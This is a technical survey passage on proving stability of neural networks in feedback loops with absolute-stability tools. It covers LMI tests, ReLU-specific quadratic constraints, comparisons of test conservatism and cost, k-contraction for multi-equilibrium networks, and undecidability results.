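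O'Shea, Zames and Falb compared the values of one nonlinearity at different times. Fazlyab and colleagues compare different neurons instead, and liken the layer number to time. In their experiments with ReLU networks, comparing neurons in different layers tightened the bounds considerably, while comparing neurons within one layer brought no improvement.

They also measured how tight the bounds were on random networks with ten inputs, each of which could vary by 0.2. For networks with two hidden layers, the true maximum output averaged 2.04. Their SDP gave an average bound of 2.52, while a faster method based on linear programming gave 7.62. With five hidden layers, the SDP bound averaged 219 and the linear programming bound averaged 3,005, but the exact method was too slow to compute the true maximum.

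### Which classical results the 2019 paper used

Fazlyab and colleagues name the S-procedure as their main tool and cite Yakubovich for it. They cite Megretski and Rantzer for quadratic constraints, Zames and Falb for slope bounds, and the book by Boyd and colleagues for the use of the S-procedure in control and optimization. Their 47 references include nothing by Lur'e or Popov and no 1990s paper on the stability of Hopfield networks. They thus got the classical ideas through *robust control*, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain components.

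In 2018 Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang had already proposed another way to verify ReLU networks with semidefinite programming. Their method uses *lifting*, which replaces products of unknowns with new unknowns. Fazlyab and colleagues consider it the closest work to their own. Its bounds were similar to theirs for shallow networks and looser for deep ones, averaging 266 for five hidden layers.

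### What a static network cannot use

A feedforward network has no trajectories along which a Lyapunov function could decrease. Popov's integral term also requires a system that evolves in time, because the proof uses the term's rate of change. Frequency plots would be uninformative because the network's linear part consists of constant matrices, which respond the same way at every frequency.

Input and output sets replace the Lyapunov function as the way to specify what is to be proved. They can also provide a limited guarantee for a feedback loop if one treats a single time step as a static function. Fazlyab and colleagues did this for an unstable plant with two state variables, controlled by a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons. They proved that each time step maps the box |xᵢ| ≤ 0.65 into itself, so a trajectory that starts in the box never leaves it, but this does not show that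 the trajectory converges. Barabanov and Prokhorov's earlier method of shrinking regions repeated the same kind of argument until only the equilibrium was left.

### The Lyapunov function returns

Yin and colleagues connected a feedforward network f to a linear plant,

x⁺ = Ax + Bu, u = f(x).

Substituting the network's equations gives a discrete-time Lur'e system with the same triangular F. The analysis uses the Lyapunov function V = (x − x̄)ᵀP(x − x̄), where x̄ is the equilibrium, with one weight per neuron. A solver finds P and the weights together.

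They usually could not expect global stability, because a network with tanh neurons has a bounded output and cannot control an unstable plant from far away. They therefore used sectors that hold only near the equilibrium:

1. Choose an interval for the input of each neuron in the first layer.
2. Compute from these the intervals for all later layers, one layer at a time.
3. For each neuron, find the narrowest sector around its equilibrium point that contains φ on its interval.
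4. Add one small LMI per first-layer neuron, to ensure that the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 contains only states for which the chosen intervals hold.

Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then stays in it and converges to x̄. The circle criterion gives the same kind of local guarantee for a saturating actuator.

A network with one neuron shows how it works. Let

x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x).

The sector [0, 1] cannot prove stability here because it includes zero feedback, for which x grows by half at every step. But when |x| ≤ r, tanh(x)/x lies between tanh(r)/r and 1, so each step multiplies x by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 − tanh(r)/r. The upper bound is below 1 for every r < 1.915, and x = 1.915 is itself an equilibrium, so the method certifies the entire region of attraction. In higher dimensions, an ellipsoid usually covers only part of the region.

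In one of their examples, a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons steered a simulated car at 28 meters per second, with limits and errors in the steering actuator. They first used only local sectors, then added an *off-by-one* constraint, which relates each neuron's output at one step to its output at the next. This constraint is a special case of the O'Shea–Zames–Falb inequality. Adding it raised the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid's size from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶, making the volume about 1.9 times as large. It also added one state variable per neuron to the analysis.

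The 2020 paper by Yin and colleagues has a direct link to the older work on recurrent networks. It separates the activations from the linear operations, following both Fazlyab and colleagues and the 2018 paper by Kim, Ríos-Patrón and Braatz on a standard form for dynamic networks. It also cites Megretski and Rantzer, and Zames and Falb. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly traces its arrangement of a linear system and ReLU neurons to the decomposition used in Lur'e's absolute stability problem. It treats several consecutive time steps as one large step, so that inequalities between pairs of neurons can link neurons at different times without adding state variables.

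### Recent work on networks in a loop

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) studies a plant, a network and an uncertain component connected in one loop. It again starts from a quadratic function, one weight per neuron, and integral quadratic constraints for the uncertain component. In the notation of the circle LMI, the neuron part of the matrix is ΓF + FᵀΓ − 2Γ, the same expression as for a layered recurrent network. The paper's main contribution is to replace the full LMI with one whose size does not depend on the number of layers.

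Like the contraction conditions for Hopfield networks, their test compares two trajectories, since biases can shift the equilibrium or leave the loop without one. For the two-neuron network f(x) = |x|, let δ denote the difference between two runs. Then, by the slope bounds,

δx² − (δy₁ + δy₂)² = 2δy₁(δx − δy₁) + 2δy₂(−δx − δy₂) + (δx − δy₁ + δy₂)² ≥ 0.

The output therefore never changes by more than the input does. This means the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between inputs, is at most 1. The bound holds without restricting the inputs to a particular set.

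Keeping only this constant allows a small-gain test, which is fast even for large networks, but Wang and colleagues point out that it discards information about how the plant and the network interact. For example, in the loop x⁺ = 0.5x − φ(x), where φ has slopes in [0, 1], the small-gain test fails because 0.5 + 1 exceeds 1. Yet each step at least halves the distance between any two trajectories, because the two terms have opposite signs and their combined slope stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

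*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses the same kind of inequality, with diagonal weights, to design controllers by solving LMIs. In *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design* (2026), Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues train a network that helps estimate a plant's state, and they choose the multiplier during training instead of beforehand. They first solve a set of LMIs with different trade-offs between fast convergence and freedom for the network. Because the conditions are linear in the unknowns, any weighted average of the solutions also guarantees convergence, at least as fast as the slowest of them. The training algorithm can therefore adjust the averaging weights without solving another SDP.

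In continuous time, Popov's integral term carries over only to controllers with one hidden layer, because it requires zero feedthrough (F = 0). Of the standard criteria that Richardson compares, only the circle criterion and the small-gain test allow nonzero feedthrough in the form he considers.

A Lyapunov function is also useful without an LMI. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to model a system's motion and another to serve as its Lyapunov function V. At every state, a formula corrects the modeled motion so that V decreases at a prescribed rate. The resulting model's region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1, whereas the ellipsoid from an LMI generally covers only part of the region.

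## Which limitations were inherited from classical control

Control engineers designed absolute stability tests for loops with one or a few poorly known components and a single desired resting state. A trained network may have thousands of nonlinearities, all known exactly to its designer, and some networks need several resting states. Researchers have removed some of these mismatches with better methods. Others are inherent in the stability problem, which no algorithm can solve for every network.

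### Covering activations the network does not have

Absolute stability tests cover a class of functions because the exact curve of a control component, such as a valve, is unknown and changes during use. A network's activation function is known and fixed, but the network still fails the test if another function in the class would destabilize it.

Suppose that two neurons control the plant ẋ = −x + u through

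u = 0.8φ(x) − 0.8φ(−x).

Consider the loop ẋ = −x + 0.8(φ(x) − φ(−x)). If φ is ReLU, then φ(x) − φ(−x) = x, so ẋ = −0.2x and the loop is stable. But the slope range [0, 1] also contains φ(y) = y, which gives ẋ = 0.6x and makes the loop unstable. Any test that guarantees stability for every φ in this slope range must therefore reject the loop, whatever multiplier it uses.

The alternative is to describe the activation more exactly. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, blame the strong conservatism of the general methods on their generality. They start from three conditions that hold together only if w is the ReLU of y:

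w ≥ 0, w − y ≥ 0, w(w − y) = 0.

For the two-neuron loop, let φ₁ = φ(x), φ₂ = φ(−x) and V = x². Then

V̇ = −0.4x² − 1.6(x − φ₁ + φ₂)² + 1.6φ₁(φ₁ − x) + 1.6φ₂(φ₂ + x) − 3.2φ₁φ₂.

The sector bound makes the third and fourth terms at most zero. The last term is at most zero because ReLU outputs are never negative, a property the sector bound does not guarantee. So V̇ ≤ −0.4x², and the loop is stable. For φ(y) = y, the last term is +3.2x², and the proof correctly fails.

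A proof of this kind holds only for ReLU. Richardson extends the approach to leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope ε for negative inputs, by writing it as ½(1 + ε)y + ½(1 − ε)|y| and deriving inequalities for |y|. No finite set of polynomial inequalities describes tanh exactly, so quadratic tests for tanh networks still cover functions besides tanh.

### Neurons that share one activation

The classical tests give each nonlinearity its own weight, so the matrix Γ of these weights is diagonal. This suits a control loop whose valve and motor have different curves, but it doesn't use the fact that a network's neurons usually share one activation function. J. C. Willems and R. W. Brockett derived inequalities for identical slope-restricted nonlinearities by 1968, and Fazlyab and colleagues used similar ones to compare pairs of neurons.

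ReLU satisfies stronger inequalities. For any two neurons i and j with inputs yᵢ and yⱼ and outputs φᵢ and φⱼ,

φᵢφⱼ ≥ 0, φᵢ(φⱼ − yⱼ) ≥ 0, (φᵢ − yᵢ)(φⱼ − yⱼ) ≥ 0,

because every factor is nonnegative. When i = j, the second product is exactly zero, so its weight may have either sign. Richardson adds the first two kinds of inequality to the circle criterion. Without feedthrough, the matrix that must be negative definite becomes

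```
PA + AᵀP     PB + CᵀVᵀ
BᵀP + VC     Q + Qᵀ − V − Vᵀ
```

Here Q is any matrix without negative entries. The matrix V replaces Γ, and its off-diagonal entries must be zero or negative, but its diagonal entries are unrestricted. Setting Q = 0 and V = Γ gives the circle LMI for the sector [0, 1]. Richardson strengthens the Popov LMI in the same way.

Nishinaka and colleagues use all three kinds of inequality. Their test certifies an example loop with two states and five neurons for which the O'Shea–Zames–Falb test with constant weights fails. The most general weights they derive form a copositive matrix. Checking copositivity is intractable in general, as it was for Kharitenko's counterexample to Carrasco's conjecture, so they allow only matrices without negative entries.

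When their LMI has no solution, they use a second LMI, its *dual*, which then always has one. If the dual solution is a matrix of rank one, it yields a starting state from which the loop never settles. In their second example, with two state variables and five neurons, that state is (−0.628, −0.778). Only one of the five neurons is active there, and the state grows as e^(0.104t) without changing direction. If the rank is higher, the loop may be stable or unstable, and they construct a sequence of larger dual LMIs that are more likely to yield such a state.

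Quadratic inequalities cannot distinguish ReLU from its mirror image min(0, y), because a quadratic form has the same value at (y, φ) and (−y, −φ). Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* that their 2025 set of constraints is as tight as possible apart from this ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless for a loop without biases. Replacing x with −x turns a ReLU loop into the same loop with min(0, y), so either both are stable or neither is.

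### Comparing neurons at different times

The inequalities above compare neurons at the same time step. *Dynamic* versions from 2025 and 2026 compare them at different time steps. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) treats a single ReLU, and the 2026 paper by Vahedi Noori and colleagues covers any number of them. The proof is nearly the same as before. The current output of neuron i and the difference φⱼ − yⱼ for neuron j several steps earlier are both nonnegative, so their product is also nonnegative.

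One neuron is enough to show the benefit. The network x⁺ = −1.5φ(x) alternates forever between two values if φ = tanh. If φ is ReLU, it reaches zero in at most two steps, but no function V = px² can prove this, because a start at x = 1 leads first to x = −1.5. Let V = x² + 3φ(x)² instead. Then

V(x⁺) − V(x) = −x² − 0.75φ(x)² − 4.5φ(x⁺)φ(x).

The last term contains the product of two successive outputs, which is nonnegative, so V decreases. This V is a Lur'e–Postnikov function because the integral of ReLU is φ²/2.

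Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested their constraints on a two-neuron network. They computed upper bounds on its *gain*, the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size. The table compares three methods as they use more past steps. The static method, which Vahedi Noori and colleagues proposed in 2024, groups several steps into one.

| Constraints | No past steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
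| Dynamic, any slopes in [0, 1] | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Static, ReLU only | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Dynamic, ReLU only | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

In this example, including one past step improved the general bound more than using the fact that the activation was ReLU. With three past steps, the ReLU bound was a third lower than the general one. In theory, the bound cannot get worse as steps are added, because the extra weights can be set to zero. The computing time rose from 0.46 to 1.34 seconds for a network with only two neurons.

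### Tests built for a few nonlinearities

A classical control loop might have one to five nonlinearities, but a neural network can have thousands. Richardson counts what four of the tests require for a loop with n states and m neurons. The Park test uses a Lyapunov function with several additional integrals based on the slope restriction.

| Test | Unknowns | LMIs |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | n(n + 1)/2 + m | 3 |
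| Popov | n(n + 1)/2 + 2m | 4 |
| Park | (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 + 10m | 12 |
| Zames–Falb | 5n(n + 1)/2 + 2n + m² | 12 |

The LMI counts include the requirements that P be positive definite and the weights nonnegative. The Zames–Falb row describes one of several ways to search for an O'Shea–Zames–Falb multiplier.

For a plant with four states and a controller with 1,000 neurons, the circle test has 1,010 unknowns, the Park test 514,510 and the Zames–Falb test 1,000,058. The number of unknowns in the circle and Popov tests grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but their main matrix still has 1,004 rows in this example. Richardson notes that the number and size of the linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) affect the solving time more than the number of unknowns does.

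The ReLU inequalities also require more computation, because V and Q have m² entries each. Only the sum Q + Qᵀ enters the ReLU circle test, so requiring Q to be symmetric removes nearly half of its unknowns without weakening the test. Requiring V to be symmetric as well removes more unknowns, but can weaken the test.

### A comparison on twelve loops

Richardson compared the tests on twelve loops. Eight came from earlier papers and had three to nine states and three to five nonlinearities. The other four were randomly generated Hopfield networks with 40, 60, 80 and 100 neurons, built to guarantee stability. In each loop, Richardson replaced φ with αφ and searched for the largest gain α at which each test could certify stability. The table gives the results for the Hopfield networks. Its last row gives the *Nyquist gain*, the value of α at which the loop with linear activations loses stability.

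| Test | 40 neurons | 60 | 80 | 100 | Unknowns for 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 5,150 |
| Popov | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5,250 |
| Park | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 20,400 |
| Zames–Falb | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 25,750 |
| Circle for ReLU | 2.05 | 2.02 | 2.12 | 2.21 | 25,050 |
| Popov for ReLU | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.34 | 25,150 |
| Nyquist gain | 2.06 | 2.70 | 2.22 | 2.75 | |

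The counts for the Park and Zames–Falb tests are lower than the general formulas give. Richardson used a different multiplier search for the Zames–Falb test in the experiments.

On these networks, the Park and Zames–Falb tests used four to five times as many unknowns as the Popov test but certified no higher gains. With a similar number of unknowns, the ReLU tests certified gains 40 to 60 percent higher. This supports using the exact activation, but it is not a fair measure of what multipliers can do, because Richardson often set the diagonal matrices in the Zames–Falb search to the identity for lack of guidance on how to choose them.

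Conservatism also accounts for only part of the gap between 1.46 and 2.75 for the largest network. The Nyquist gain assumes that every neuron has the same linear activation, whereas the circle and Popov tests must also cover neurons with different gains, which could destabilize the network earlier. The Nyquist gain is an upper limit only for tests that cover linear activations, although Richardson treats it as a limit for every test. A ReLU test can exceed it. For example, the controller u = 0.8φ(x) − 0.8φ(−x) loses stability at α = 0.625 with linear activations and at α = 1.25 with ReLU.

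The results on the eight smaller loops were more varied:

- In two of them, every test reached the Nyquist gain. One of the two is a positive system, for which Aizerman's conjecture is true.
- In a loop with nine states and three nonlinearities, the circle test certified gains up to 21, the Popov test up to 434, and the ReLU version of the Popov test beyond 100,000.
- In a loop with six states and four nonlinearities, the general tests certified between 0.19 and 0.28. The ReLU version of the Popov test certified 0.50, and a version based on |y| certified 0.61, compared with a Nyquist gain of 0.82.
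- In another loop of the same size, the Park and Zames–Falb tests certified 0.0845 and the ReLU version of the Popov test only 0.0830.

Richardson also timed the tests on an Apple M1 Pro processor, using the four Hopfield networks at α = 1, where every test succeeds. The circle and Popov tests were by far the fastest. The full ReLU tests were among the slowest, and their times grew with network size about as fast as those of the Zames–Falb test. Making V and Q symmetric reduced their times to about those of the Park test. Richardson therefore recommends trying the circle and Popov tests first, then the symmetric ReLU tests, and the full ReLU tests only if those fail.

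In discrete time the ranking was similar, but the Park test needed 131,400 unknowns for 100 neurons and was practical only for the network with 40 neurons. The largest network tested had 100 neurons, far fewer than many trained networks have.

### Networks with more than one resting state

Richardson points out that none of the criteria in the comparison gives global results for systems with several equilibria, such as associative memories, or with *limit cycles*, the isolated periodic orbits that some networks are designed to produce. More precise inequalities cannot change this, because the proof has to establish a different property.

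One candidate is *k-contraction*, the shrinking of small k-dimensional volumes. Ordinary contraction is the case k = 1. If the equations of a 2-contracting network do not change with time, every bounded trajectory converges to an equilibrium, but different trajectories may reach different ones. For k = 3, limit cycles are also possible.

Richardson's condition covers all activations with slopes in [0, g]. Let αₖ be the average of the k largest eigenvalues of ½(A + Aᵀ), and let σᵢ denote the i-th largest singular value. The network is k-contracting if αₖ is negative and

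g² Σᵢ σᵢ(B)²σᵢ(C)² < kαₖ²,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to k. For the Hopfield network ẋ = −x + Wφ(x) + u with slopes in [0, 1], this reduces to

σ₁(W)² + … + σₖ(W)² < k.

For k = 1 this is the norm bound, one of the oldest tests for a single equilibrium. For k = 2 it allows networks with memories. Suppose two tanh neurons excite themselves and each other with strength 0.65. The singular values of W are 1.3 and 0, and their squares sum to 1.69. The network therefore fails the condition for k = 1, where the limit is 1, but passes it for k = 2, where the limit is 2. Without input, the network has stable equilibria near (0.98, 0.98) and (−0.98, −0.98).

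The condition is conservative because it does not account for the signs and arrangement of the weights. For example, it fails for k = 2 in a network of two tanh neurons that stores two memories through mutual excitation of strength 1.5. Both singular values are 1.5, so their squares sum to 4.5, which exceeds 2. Yet areas in this network shrink as e^(−2t), because the diagonal entries of its linearization are always −1.

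Richardson also derives formulas for weights that satisfy the conditions, so ordinary gradient-based training can be restricted to k-contracting networks. The tests used simulated data on opinion dynamics, a Hopfield network and a simple attractor. When the starting points lay outside the training range and contained noise, the k-contracting networks were about ten times as accurate as existing models. The guarantee does not establish how many equilibria a network has or which one a given starting point leads to.

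### No algorithm for every network

Even for one known activation, an exact and general test may be impossible. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, studied the network

x⁺ = σ(Ax),

where σ acts on each neuron separately, leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and cuts off larger ones at ±1. The entries of A are rational numbers. They proved that no algorithm can take any such matrix and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag had conjectured this.

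The proof uses the fact that such networks can simulate any *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Encode the tape in two numbers, one for the symbols on each side of the machine's current position. With the symbols 0 and 1, for example, write 0 as the digit 0 and 1 as the digit 2 in base 4. The sequence 1, 0, 1 becomes 2/4 + 0/16 + 2/64 = 0.53125.
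2. Represent a move along the tape by arithmetic. Removing the first symbol a turns the number x into 4x − 2a, which here gives 0.125, the code for 0, 1. Each rule of the machine is a linear map plus a constant, and the leading digits determine which rule applies.
3. Use a theorem by Hooper, according to which no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine eventually halts from every possible configuration.
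4. Carry this result over to stability by way of an intermediate problem, whether a continuous system made of such pieces has a trajectory that stays in a given hyperplane.

Blondel and colleagues also show that an algorithm can eventually confirm that a stable network is stable, but may never finish if the network is unstable. The algorithm first checks that all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in absolute value, then computes the set of states the network can reach from the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ after one step, two steps and so on. Once this set lies strictly inside the cube, no neuron saturates again and the state decays to zero. Barabanov and Prokhorov's method of shrinking regions uses a similar idea.

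Even when a network reaches zero from every starting point, no computable function of its number of neurons, n, limits how many steps it can take. For infinitely many n, for example, some such network takes more than 2ⁿ steps from some starting points, whereas a linear network that reaches zero from every starting point does so within n steps. Finding a periodic orbit, which proved instability in the counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture, does not always work here either, because some of these networks are not globally stable but have no periodic orbit other than the origin.

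Some conservatism is therefore unavoidable. An algorithm that always stops and never certifies an unstable network must reject some stable ones, or it would solve the undecidable problem. In particular, no algorithm can turn every A into an LMI that has a solution exactly when the network is stable. Particular cases can still be settled. The problem is decidable for symmetric A, but it remains undecidable for *nilpotent* A (matrices with a power equal to zero), even though the network without saturation would then always reach zero. The theorem leaves open whether absolute stability for a whole class of activations is decidable.

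Later results apply to networks that control a plant. Saturation is a small ReLU network, since

σ(v) = max(0, v + 1) − max(0, v − 1) − 1.

In *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021), Korda proved that the stability of a linear plant with a ReLU controller is undecidable. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is also undecidable whether a ReLU-controlled system ever reaches a given set of states, even with a trivial plant, integer weights and one known starting state. Stability can also be undecidable without a neural network. In *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026), Löfberg proves this for model predictive control, a widely used industrial method that chooses each action by solving an optimization problem, even if the controller looks only one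 step ahead.

### ReLU loops without biases

For the saturated network, local stability is easy to decide because the system is linear near the origin, while global stability is undecidable. In a ReLU loop without biases, local and global stability are equivalent. ReLU satisfies φ(αy) = αφ(y) for every α ≥ 0, so multiplying the starting state by α multiplies the whole trajectory by α. If all trajectories that start within some small distance of the origin converge to it, then so do all others, because each is a scaled copy of one that starts nearby. Nishinaka and colleagues prove this in continuous time, and Richardson proves it in discrete time too.

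Networks with biases need not have this property. For example, the neuron ẋ = −x + 2max(0, x − 1) returns to zero from every state below 2 but goes to infinity from every state above 2.

Richardson first requires the origin to be the only equilibrium and gives a sufficient condition for this that involves 2ᵐ matrices for m neurons. However, local asymptotic stability of the origin already implies this uniqueness, because if x̄ were another equilibrium, αx̄ would be one for every α > 0, and some of these would be arbitrarily close to the origin.

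When a global test fails on a tanh network, an engineer can still look for a region from which the network converges, as Yin and colleagues did with local sectors. For a ReLU loop without biases, Richardson concludes that this search is futile, because any such region would imply global stability. A stronger global test may still prove the loop stable.

The equivalence also makes local stability as hard to decide as global stability. Different neurons are active in different directions from the origin, so a ReLU loop is not linear there, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix do not determine whether it is stable. A scaling property does not by itself guarantee an exact test either. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves undecidability for a class of differential equations whose trajectories also scale, although that class does not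 include ReLU loops.
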